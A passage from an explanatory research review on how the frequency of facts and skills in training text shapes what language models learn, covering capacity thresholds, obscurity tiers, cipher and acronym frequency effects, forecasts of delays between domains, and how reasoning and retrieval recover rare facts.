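In their web text, α was about 0.283. A model ten times as large therefore gains about 1/19 as much from one more unit of capacity spent on web text, since 10^1.283 ≈ 19. In the example above, the 4 points fall to 0.21, and the critical ratio drops from 25% to 1.7%. Another tenfold increase in size lowers the ratio to 0.09%.

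The product *r* × *p* is a single fact's frequency in the whole mixture, so the formula also gives the minimum frequency at which a model of a given size will learn a fact. Real facts vary enormously in frequency, and a real model should have a cutoff somewhere along the long tail, learning most facts above it and missing most below it. A larger model has a lower cutoff.

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies, with the biographies making up 1% of the training mixture. For models of several sizes, they took the minimum frequency to be that of the most frequent group on which accuracy was below 80%. This minimum was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, fairly close to the predicted 1.283. On PopQA questions, the number of Wikipedia page views that a fact needed also generally fell as a power of model size,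 but at different rates in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

With the measured exponent, learning a fact ten times rarer takes a model about seven times as large. Smith and colleagues' curve for scholarly references implied a model only about twice as large, though their task probably makes rare topics look easier to learn than they are. This difference would change any forecast of how long fields with little text will lag behind.

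The knapsack argument is probably only part of the explanation. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker before every useful passage, the twentyfold loss from junk text shrank to twofold. The marker added no capacity and made no fact more frequent, so some of the loss must come from how training proceeds rather than from optimally allocating limited capacity.

### Far from current practice

These experiments used much higher mixing ratios and much smaller models than developers use. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up less than 0.1% of the OLMo 2 mixture, whereas the biographies had to make up more than 30% of the training mixture to be learned. Gu and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

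According to the theory, these differences partly cancel out, because larger models have lower thresholds. With the measured exponent, increasing model size from 410 million to 1.6 trillion parameters divides the threshold by about 14,000. The 1.28 million biographies would then need to make up about 0.004% of the mixture instead of roughly 35%. This is a very long extrapolation, so the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

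It also suggests that the largest models may leave many rare facts unlearned because the facts appear too few times, even though the models have room for them. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, 0.004% is about 600 million tokens, enough for each biography to appear about five times. The theory assumes that a model has trained long enough to learn everything worth storing, and five exposures may well be too few for that.

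### Seven tiers of obscurity

Models trained on the same text should differ mainly on rare facts, since common facts appear often enough for every model to learn them. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often facts occurred in the training text shared by models of several sizes and designs. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones.

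Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* extends the comparison to much larger models. Its 1,400 questions come mainly from GPT-5, the public database Wikidata, and records of computer science researchers. The paper sorts them into seven tiers based on which of six reference models answered them correctly. These models range from a version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third-smallest model answered it correctly and the second-smallest did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong.

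Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 3 includes one about the year of the Battle of Hastings. Tier 5 includes a question about when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (1810), and tier 7 includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). The table gives percentage scores for five models that were not used to set the tiers.

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
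|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 99 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |

Within each tier, scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow:

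score = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(log *N* − *m*))).

*N* is the number of parameters, *L* is the level at which the curve flattens out, *k* is its steepness, and *m* is the value of log *N* at which the score reaches half of *L*. Each harder tier reaches its midpoint at a larger model size. The average of the seven staggered curves is close to a straight line, so overall accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The tiers are learned in sequence, however, so their gains differ. A tenfold increase adds about 30 points in tier 4, where most of the climb falls within the range of sizes tested, but only 7 points in tier 1, which nearly all models have mastered, and 2 points in tier 7, which few have begun to learn.

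Factors other than size also affect these scores. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answers without reasoning first, it scores 34% in tier 5 and 16% in tier 6, well below the smaller DeepSeek V3.

This is the most direct measurement so far of whether larger models learn progressively rarer facts. It tests models from 19 developers, differing in size by a factor of more than 10,000, on the same questions. The model size needed to learn a fact rises as the fact becomes rarer, as the capacity argument predicts. Earlier studies that counted documents covered only a few older model families.

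Li's method builds in some of the order. Li used models' answers to define the tiers, and dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. But the method did not force dozens of other models to score lower on the same tiers, so their agreement is evidence of a common order.

The evidence for a link with frequency is weaker because Li did not count training documents. On 78 questions about entities with Wikipedia page views, the correlation between views and the proportion of models that answered correctly was 0.77. For the 345 researchers, the rank correlation with citations was 0.58. The median researcher in tier 3 had 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in tier 7.

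Kandpal and colleagues found with trivia questions that models can be unfamiliar with some facts about even a famous subject. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years only 47%. For entities with articles in five or fewer, they got names right 30% of the time and founding years 26%.

Similarly, models recognised researchers in programming languages 44% of the time and researchers in computer architecture only 18%, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li suggests that tutorials, blog posts and software documentation explain the gap, but did not measure them. If that is right, the amount of informal writing around a profession may be a better guide to how much models learn about it than the size of its formal literature.

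Li has said that AI agents produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, with no outside review before publication. In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked the first version and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version removes 89 questions and no longer penalises wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The test is clearly a poor way to estimate the size of a closed model, but the relationship between size and recall among open models is much more reliable.

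### Why facts take up space and skills compress

Newer models score barely higher on Li's questions than older models of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. One published estimate, the densing law, is that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. If that applied to Li's questions, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 percentage points a month, roughly ten times what Li measured.

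Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this result in the first version of the data. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and repeated the analysis without the reference models and without the versions that reason before answering. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time.

Li also estimated the monthly gain on four published tests for models of a fixed size. The gain was 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond, which relies heavily on reasoning, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it was 0.03 points, though only ten models had published scores. Better training methods have helped less on tests that depend more on recall.

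The likely reason is that skills can be compressed and arbitrary facts cannot. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and a model can't work out that Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810 from anything else it has learned about the town. A thousand unrelated founding years take about 9,000 bits, however good the training method. By contrast, the slope of a line through two points is always the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. That short rule answers nearly 100 million questions with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99. Better training can help a small model find such rules and apply them reliably without giving it more space for facts.

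This argument sets a strict limit only on models that already store as many facts as they can. If current models store much less than 2 bits of facts per parameter, better training could still improve their recall. The lack of progress may be partly due to developers choosing to devote more training to code and mathematics.

Li's revised scoring treats "I don't know" as a failure, so refusals could also hide some progress. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the first version of the scoring, which penalised wrong answers but not refusals, showed no improvement over time either.

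The distinction suggests that a model may reach human level on a professional examination that mostly tests reasoning from widely known principles through better training, without being larger than its predecessor. An examination that demands thousands of rarely stated details, such as local regulations or the specifications of uncommon equipment, will probably require a larger model or more training text, unless the model can look the answers up.

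Skills also need enough examples, even though they take up little space. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked slope problems, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. They tested the models on 1,000 randomly generated problems. Accuracy jumped at a critical mixing ratio and a critical model size, much as it had for the biographies.

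## Whether skills are learned in order of frequency, and the delay this predicts

When a model can't store everything, it tends to learn common facts and miss rare ones. If the same is true of skills, we could estimate roughly when models acquire a skill from the amount of text that demonstrates it, and convert a difference in data share into a delay in years. The conversion only works if frequency sets the order of learning, but difficulty and prerequisites may matter as much.

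### Skills as separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat everything a network learns as a collection of separate units, or quanta. A unit might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In their model, a network either has a unit or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used units first. The frequencies follow a power law, much like word frequencies under Zipf's law:

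*p*(*k*) = *k*^(−(α + 1)) / ζ(α + 1).

*p*(*k*) is the chance that the *k*th most used unit helps predict a random token, α is a positive constant, and ζ(α + 1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the loss on a token is *b* before the network learns the unit it needs and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* units still pays an extra *b* − *a* on every token that needs a later unit. Its average loss is therefore *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the total frequency of the unlearned units. Approximating that total with an integral gives

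average loss ≈ *a* + [(*b* − *a*) / (α × ζ(α + 1))] × *n*^(−α).

A model learns each unit suddenly, but there are so many units that the average loss falls smoothly, as a power of *n*. This would explain why language models' loss falls predictably as they grow, while some of their abilities appear abruptly.

Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs τ examples of a unit to learn it. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*(*k*) examples of unit *k*, so the last unit learned, *n*, is the one for which *D* × *p*(*n*) = τ. Therefore *n* grows in proportion to *D*^(1/(α + 1)). They estimated α at 0.083 from the loss of the Pythia models. At that value, a network trained on ten times as much data learns about 8.4 times as many units, but its loss above the floor falls by only about 16%, because the new units are all rare.

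The model works well on an artificial task designed to fit it. Each input had a code for one of 500 subtasks, followed by 100 random binary digits. The network had to determine the parity of three particular digits (whether their sum was odd or even). Each subtask used a different set of three, and some subtasks were much more frequent than others. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

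The evidence from language models was much more tentative. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill. When they plotted group size against rank on logarithmic scales, the slope was −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many other theories. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Several units may contribute to each of those tokens, or learning may not come in discrete units at all. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

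Models might learn frequent skills first because those skills are easier, regardless of their frequency. Board games can separate the two explanations. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. In Connect Four, the most frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate, because so many continuations are possible. The networks still predicted the outcome best from these positions, but their error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, without the sharp step that the quantization model predicts.

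In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that the time needed to learn a unit is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. Difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. In a test on 64 parity tasks of equal complexity, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so frequency largely determined the order of learning when difficulty was equal. They have not yet tested the relation on ordinary text or on large language models.

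### Dominoes and prerequisites

If learning time is proportional to 1/frequency, a skill that is ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long. The network made little progress on it until it had mastered the common one, then improved rapidly.

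The likely reason is the optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimiser changes each parameter in proportion to the error signal, so a rare skill, whose signal is weak, improves slowly throughout training. SignGD instead changes every parameter by the same small amount and uses the signal only to choose the direction. A common skill determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. Its signal then fades, and the rare skill can improve at full speed. Adam, the popular optimiser that Liu and colleagues used in the parity experiment, behaves somewhere between the two.

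For skills with frequencies of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the quantization model predicts learning times in the ratio 1:10:100, while a strict domino sequence gives 1:2:3. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with the best Adam settings, the loss generally fell at a rate between the two predictions.

Under the domino account, the delay is shorter, but skills are still learned in order of frequency. Prerequisites can change that order. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, the network learned the most frequent of three skills last, because it depended on a second skill, which depended on the rarest.

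Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that training on prerequisite tasks can strongly affect whether a network learns a harder task. Their networks had to compute the parity of 16 digits, which a network can do by combining four parities of 4 digits each. Of 40 networks that were also trained on the four component tasks, 27 learned the combined task. None of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it, though they saw at least as many examples of it. The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and don't claim that effects on real tasks are as strong.

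Networks can also learn a skill before its prerequisites if the skill is frequent enough in training. When combined tasks came up five times as often as their components, the networks that Minniti and colleagues trained learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently without building on the components.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether real language models learn skills in a common order. They ran saved copies of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, followed by capitalizing letters, changing word forms, translating, and finally the harder combinations. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", emerged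 no earlier than its components. In the other 22 it emerged earlier, so learning the components first is often not strictly required.

The model Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture that leaned towards code, but the orders in which they learned skills had a correlation of 0.87. This is some evidence that data share isn't the main influence on the order, at least for elementary skills. However, almost any large collection of text contains examples of copying and capital letters, while coverage of mining or tax law varies much more between collections.

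Prerequisites might help explain why GPT-4 did badly at competitive programming despite plentiful public code. Programmers usually publish the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it, so training text could contain a lot of code but few examples of a skill that the contests require. Nobody has measured how scarce such reasoning is, so this is a guess.

### The same skill with common and rare inputs

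Law and mining differ in difficulty as well as in amount of text. A cleaner test keeps the skill the same and varies how often the training text demonstrates it.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked models trained on the Pile to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second no higher than 50. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was more accurate when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth, by 78 percentage points in multiplication and 17 in addition. Its average accuracy was 36% in multiplication and 88% in addition.

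Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile. Some of the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers probably reflects difficulty, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. But accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 23 and multiplying by 24, which are about equally hard. The gap almost disappeared when converting decades to years, a task GPT-J had nearly mastered. Two-digit multiplication is easy for the leading models of 2026, so the same test would probably show little or no gap for them.

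The contrast is even sharper for ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". The same procedure decodes every shift, but people use some shifts much more than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that the most common shifts in C4 were 13 (used on online forums to hide spoilers), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others.

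They found similar gaps in other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it had to answer without reasoning first. The last row is a control, because its two versions are about equally common.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
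| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented version, with "-uv" | 13% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order (similar frequency) | 80% |

Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in C4, and GPT-4 was much better at sorting in alphabetical order. Mentions of ascending and descending order differ by a factor of only 1.5, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions. Reversing an order is therefore unlikely to be hard for the model in itself.

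Frequency did not predict every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues point out that most examples with a shift of 13 are in forum posts, whereas shifts of 1 and 3 mostly appear in explanations of how ciphers work. GPT-4's training text may have included more explanations and fewer forum posts than C4. A model may also learn more from one explanation than from many unexplained examples.

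Much of the gap closes when models work through a problem before answering. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, averaged 32% when it worked through the letters one at a time, and was nearly perfect when it converted the letters to numbers first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including 99.9% on second-letter acronyms. The gap returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". On ciphers and acronyms, o1 also generated far more reasoning tokens for the rare version.

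Later tests still found weaknesses on uncommon ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary sentences exactly right with a shift of 12. *CipherBank* (2025) tested several kinds of cipher and found that no model excelled at all of them, not even reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), better instructions helped most on the less common shifts, as one would expect if models knew the general procedure but applied it unreliably. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 reason far better and can probably decode any simple shift, so only harder tasks would show whether they still do better on common versions.

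There is less controlled evidence for programming. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. In a 2023 experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what Python code would do if the numbering began at 1, and the models did worse than with the usual numbering. The code is otherwise the same, so the models probably did worse because the convention was unfamiliar.

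We can't infer from this result how far models lag in programming languages with little public code, because languages differ in difficulty and share many ideas. A model that has learned what a loop does from Python may need only a few examples to write one in another language. The second language's share of the training text would then understate how much relevant text the model had seen.

### From data share to years

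Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Their threshold of τ examples leads to a simple formula for the delay between two domains. Suppose that models master a domain once they have trained on *E* tokens about it. Let *s* be the domain's data share, *D* the size of today's training runs in tokens, and *g* the factor by which training runs grow each year. A model released *t* years from now trains on *s* × *D* × *g*^*t* tokens about the domain. Setting this equal to *E* and solving for *t* gives

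*t* = ln(*E* / (*s* × *D*)) / ln(*g*).

If two domains have shares *s*₁ and *s*₂, subtracting one crossing time from the other gives

delay = ln(*s*₁ / *s*₂) / ln(*g*).

The predicted delay depends only on the ratio of the two shares and the growth rate, because *E* and *D* cancel out. We don't need to know how much text a model needs for mastery or how large training runs are today.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the datasets used to train language models grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. The other two growth rates in the table are illustrative.

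| Growth in training data per year | Delay for a threefold gap in share | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (illustrative) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.7 times (Epoch AI) | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times (illustrative) | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

Training data may be growing more slowly than 3.7 times a year. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If developers split the growth equally between the two, training data would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, and a hundredfold gap in share would mean a delay of 5.7 years.

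The predicted delays are short for broad fields. At growth of 3.7 times a year, the sevenfold gap between the largest and smallest of Wettig and colleagues' web topics means a delay of about a year and a half. A narrow profession with a thousandth as much text as a common one would lag behind it by about 5.3 years.

Gaps between model releases would hide many of these delays. If a developer's next model trains on ten times as much text as the last, every domain that had at least a tenth of the tokens it needed, but not all of them, will reach human level in the same release.

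### How the prediction could fail

Domains may need different amounts of text. If the required amounts are *E*₁ and *E*₂, the delay becomes

delay = ln[(*s*₁ × *E*₂) / (*s*₂ × *E*₁)] / ln(*g*).

At a growth rate of 3.7 times a year, a small field that needs twice as much text as a large one falls behind by an extra half a year. But if the large field has a hundred times as much text and also needs a hundred times as much, models will master both at the same time. One field could need more text than another because it has more separate facts, depends on a rare prerequisite, or has a higher human standard to match.

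The formula also assumes that a domain with a tenth of another's share needs ten times as much total training. In the two-task experiment behind the domino account, a task with a tenth of the frequency needed only about twice as much. If the same held for whole domains, the delay for a tenfold gap would fall from 1.8 years to about half a year. Limited model capacity lengthens the delay. Below the critical mixing ratio, extra exposures barely help, so a small domain needs larger models as well as more text.

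Data shares change when developers alter their mixtures. Wettig and colleagues' educational filter nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology. By the formula, at a growth rate of 3.7, this increase is equivalent to about a year of progress. A developer who favoured a small field in the same way could bring its crossing date forward by about a year without larger training runs.

The growth rate also cannot stay constant for long. According to Epoch AI, the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of words, and the largest public collections are only about ten times as big, even before filtering. If training sets kept growing by a factor of 3.7 a year, they would reach that size in less than two years. If growth then slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the delay for a hundredfold gap would increase to more than 11 years. Text about a small field could run out sooner. Developers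 can repeat documents to increase exposures, but this adds no new facts or explanations.

The formula counts only text about the domain, so it leaves out what models learn from other domains and from post-training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and o1 nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks on the standard tests. Such an advance can raise many rare skills to human level at once, even if their shares of the training text differ a hundredfold.

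## How reasoning and document search recover rare facts

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. More training text or a larger model would help if the fact is missing. If the fact is stored, reasoning before answering may be enough to recall it. A model can also search for a document that contains the answer instead of relying on memory. Reasoning and search both make a model's accuracy on a fact depend less on how often the training text mentions it.

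### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) aimed to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't access. They say a model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in its original context, and recalls the fact if it can also answer questions about it. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

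One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second encoding question, they gave it the same passage and asked for the bassist's name. Without the passage, they asked two differently worded "direct" questions about who the bassist was and two "reverse" questions about which band Paterson had formed. They also asked multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

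Calderon and colleagues asked each of 13 models every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions without reasoning, and as known if it passed all four open questions that came without the passage. The table shows the percentage of facts in each of the five resulting profiles for four models, two of them from Google's open Gemma 3 family.

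| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
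| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%, respectively.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from their definitions, since recall requires passing all four questions and encoding requires passing only one out of two. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Exams usually ask about a fact in one direction, so recall would probably fail less often on them.

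Among the Gemma 3 models, direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts at 1 billion parameters to about 47% at 27 billion. By this measure, recall improved a great deal with size, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't necessarily have better recall. Recall failures did rise from 13% to 32% of all facts, but the largest model had encoded five times as many facts as the smallest, so it had many more opportunities to fail.

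### Rare and popular facts

Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by Wikipedia page views and compared the least popular fifth with the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern. Small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had much larger gaps in encoding, as one would expect if they lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

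Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 points for popular facts. With reasoning, the model recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had encoded, almost the same share as for popular facts without reasoning. Better recall of rare facts may also explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much better on Li's obscure questions when it reasoned first.

Reasoning models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. They recovered only 5 to 15% of the facts they had not encoded, according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary for Google Research. The full paper also gives a range of 5 to 20%. If reasoning mainly helped models deduce or guess answers, the two rates should have been closer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the unencoded facts may also have been harder to guess.

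### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helps models recall facts such as a bassist's name, which is surprising because remembering a name doesn't take several logical steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and found two likely causes.

Reasoning helps partly by giving the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length itself mattered. But beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, performance on SimpleQA fell, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

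Reasoning also helps because related facts can help the model recall the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

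Recalling related facts can also mislead the model, because it may invent some of them. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. In a field with little training text, the related facts are likely to be rare too. A model may then recall fewer facts that help it reach the answer and invent more, so reasoning could help less than it does on Wikipedia facts.

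Training can improve this kind of recall, though mostly for easier facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for answering trivia questions correctly. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On the much more obscure questions in SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. A model with 20 billion parameters has probably not encoded most of those facts, in which case better recall can't help.

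### Wikipedia is a favourable case

The finding that leading models encode nearly everything applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers widely train on and many other websites copy or paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could also study small models. They checked the questions with web search and discarded a fact if the search did not give a single clear answer.

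Even a "rare" fact in WikiProfile appears in the first paragraph of an encyclopedia article. The settings of an uncommon machine, described once in a supplier's PDF, may be several orders of magnitude rarer. Results on WikiProfile are weak evidence about whether models encode such facts, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other collections of text.

The researchers automated the steps that turn Wikipedia articles into questions, and they suggest using the same steps on specialist collections. A similar test built from regulations on mining or from repair manuals could show whether a model's errors in that field come from missing training text or from poor recall. Running the full Wikipedia test on one leading model costs about $500.

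### Reading instead of remembering

Retrieval gives a model the text it needs when it answers a question. A search program called a retriever picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then has to find the answer in those passages, a skill it can learn from text on any subject. In principle, one document that the retriever can find can replace the hundreds or thousands of training documents a model might need to remember a fact.

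Kandpal and colleagues first gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. Like the human annotators, the models now did better on facts with fewer relevant documents, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles about them shorter.

In practice, the retriever has to find the passage first. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. They added the top three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt. The models did better than from memory at every document count, again with the largest gains on rare facts.

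A mild dependence on document count remained, because BM25 found the answer less often when a fact had few relevant documents. A likely reason is that a fact stated in many places gives the retriever more chances to find wording close to the question's. Suppose that each passage stating a fact has an independent 30% chance of appearing in the search results. The chance that at least one of *n* passages appears is

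1 − 0.7^*n*.

This comes to 30% for one passage, 66% for three and 97% for ten. The first few documents improve search a great deal and the next thousand add very little, whereas accuracy from memory keeps rising as the number of documents grows into the thousands.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how much training retrieval can replace. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of web text, then let them search collections of up to 20 billion tokens. They measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers on nine tests. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, each token in the searchable collection replaced more than one token of further training. Below that point, retrieval was a poor substitute for training, perhaps because the models had not yet learned to use the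 retrieved text.

Singh and colleagues also compared searching new text with searching text that the models had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the old text gave 72 to 92% of the improvement that came from searching new text. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing models text that they had seen before but could not use from memory. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had failed to encode that text or had encoded it but failed to recall it, and much larger models might behave differently.

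### Web search when training exposure is close to zero

Current models gain little from search on well-known subjects. Each question in *HotpotQA* combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article. *CMASS* (2026) reports that the model Sol answered 89.7% of them correctly from memory and 94.6% with retrieval. The score from memory may be high partly because Sol was trained on the questions.

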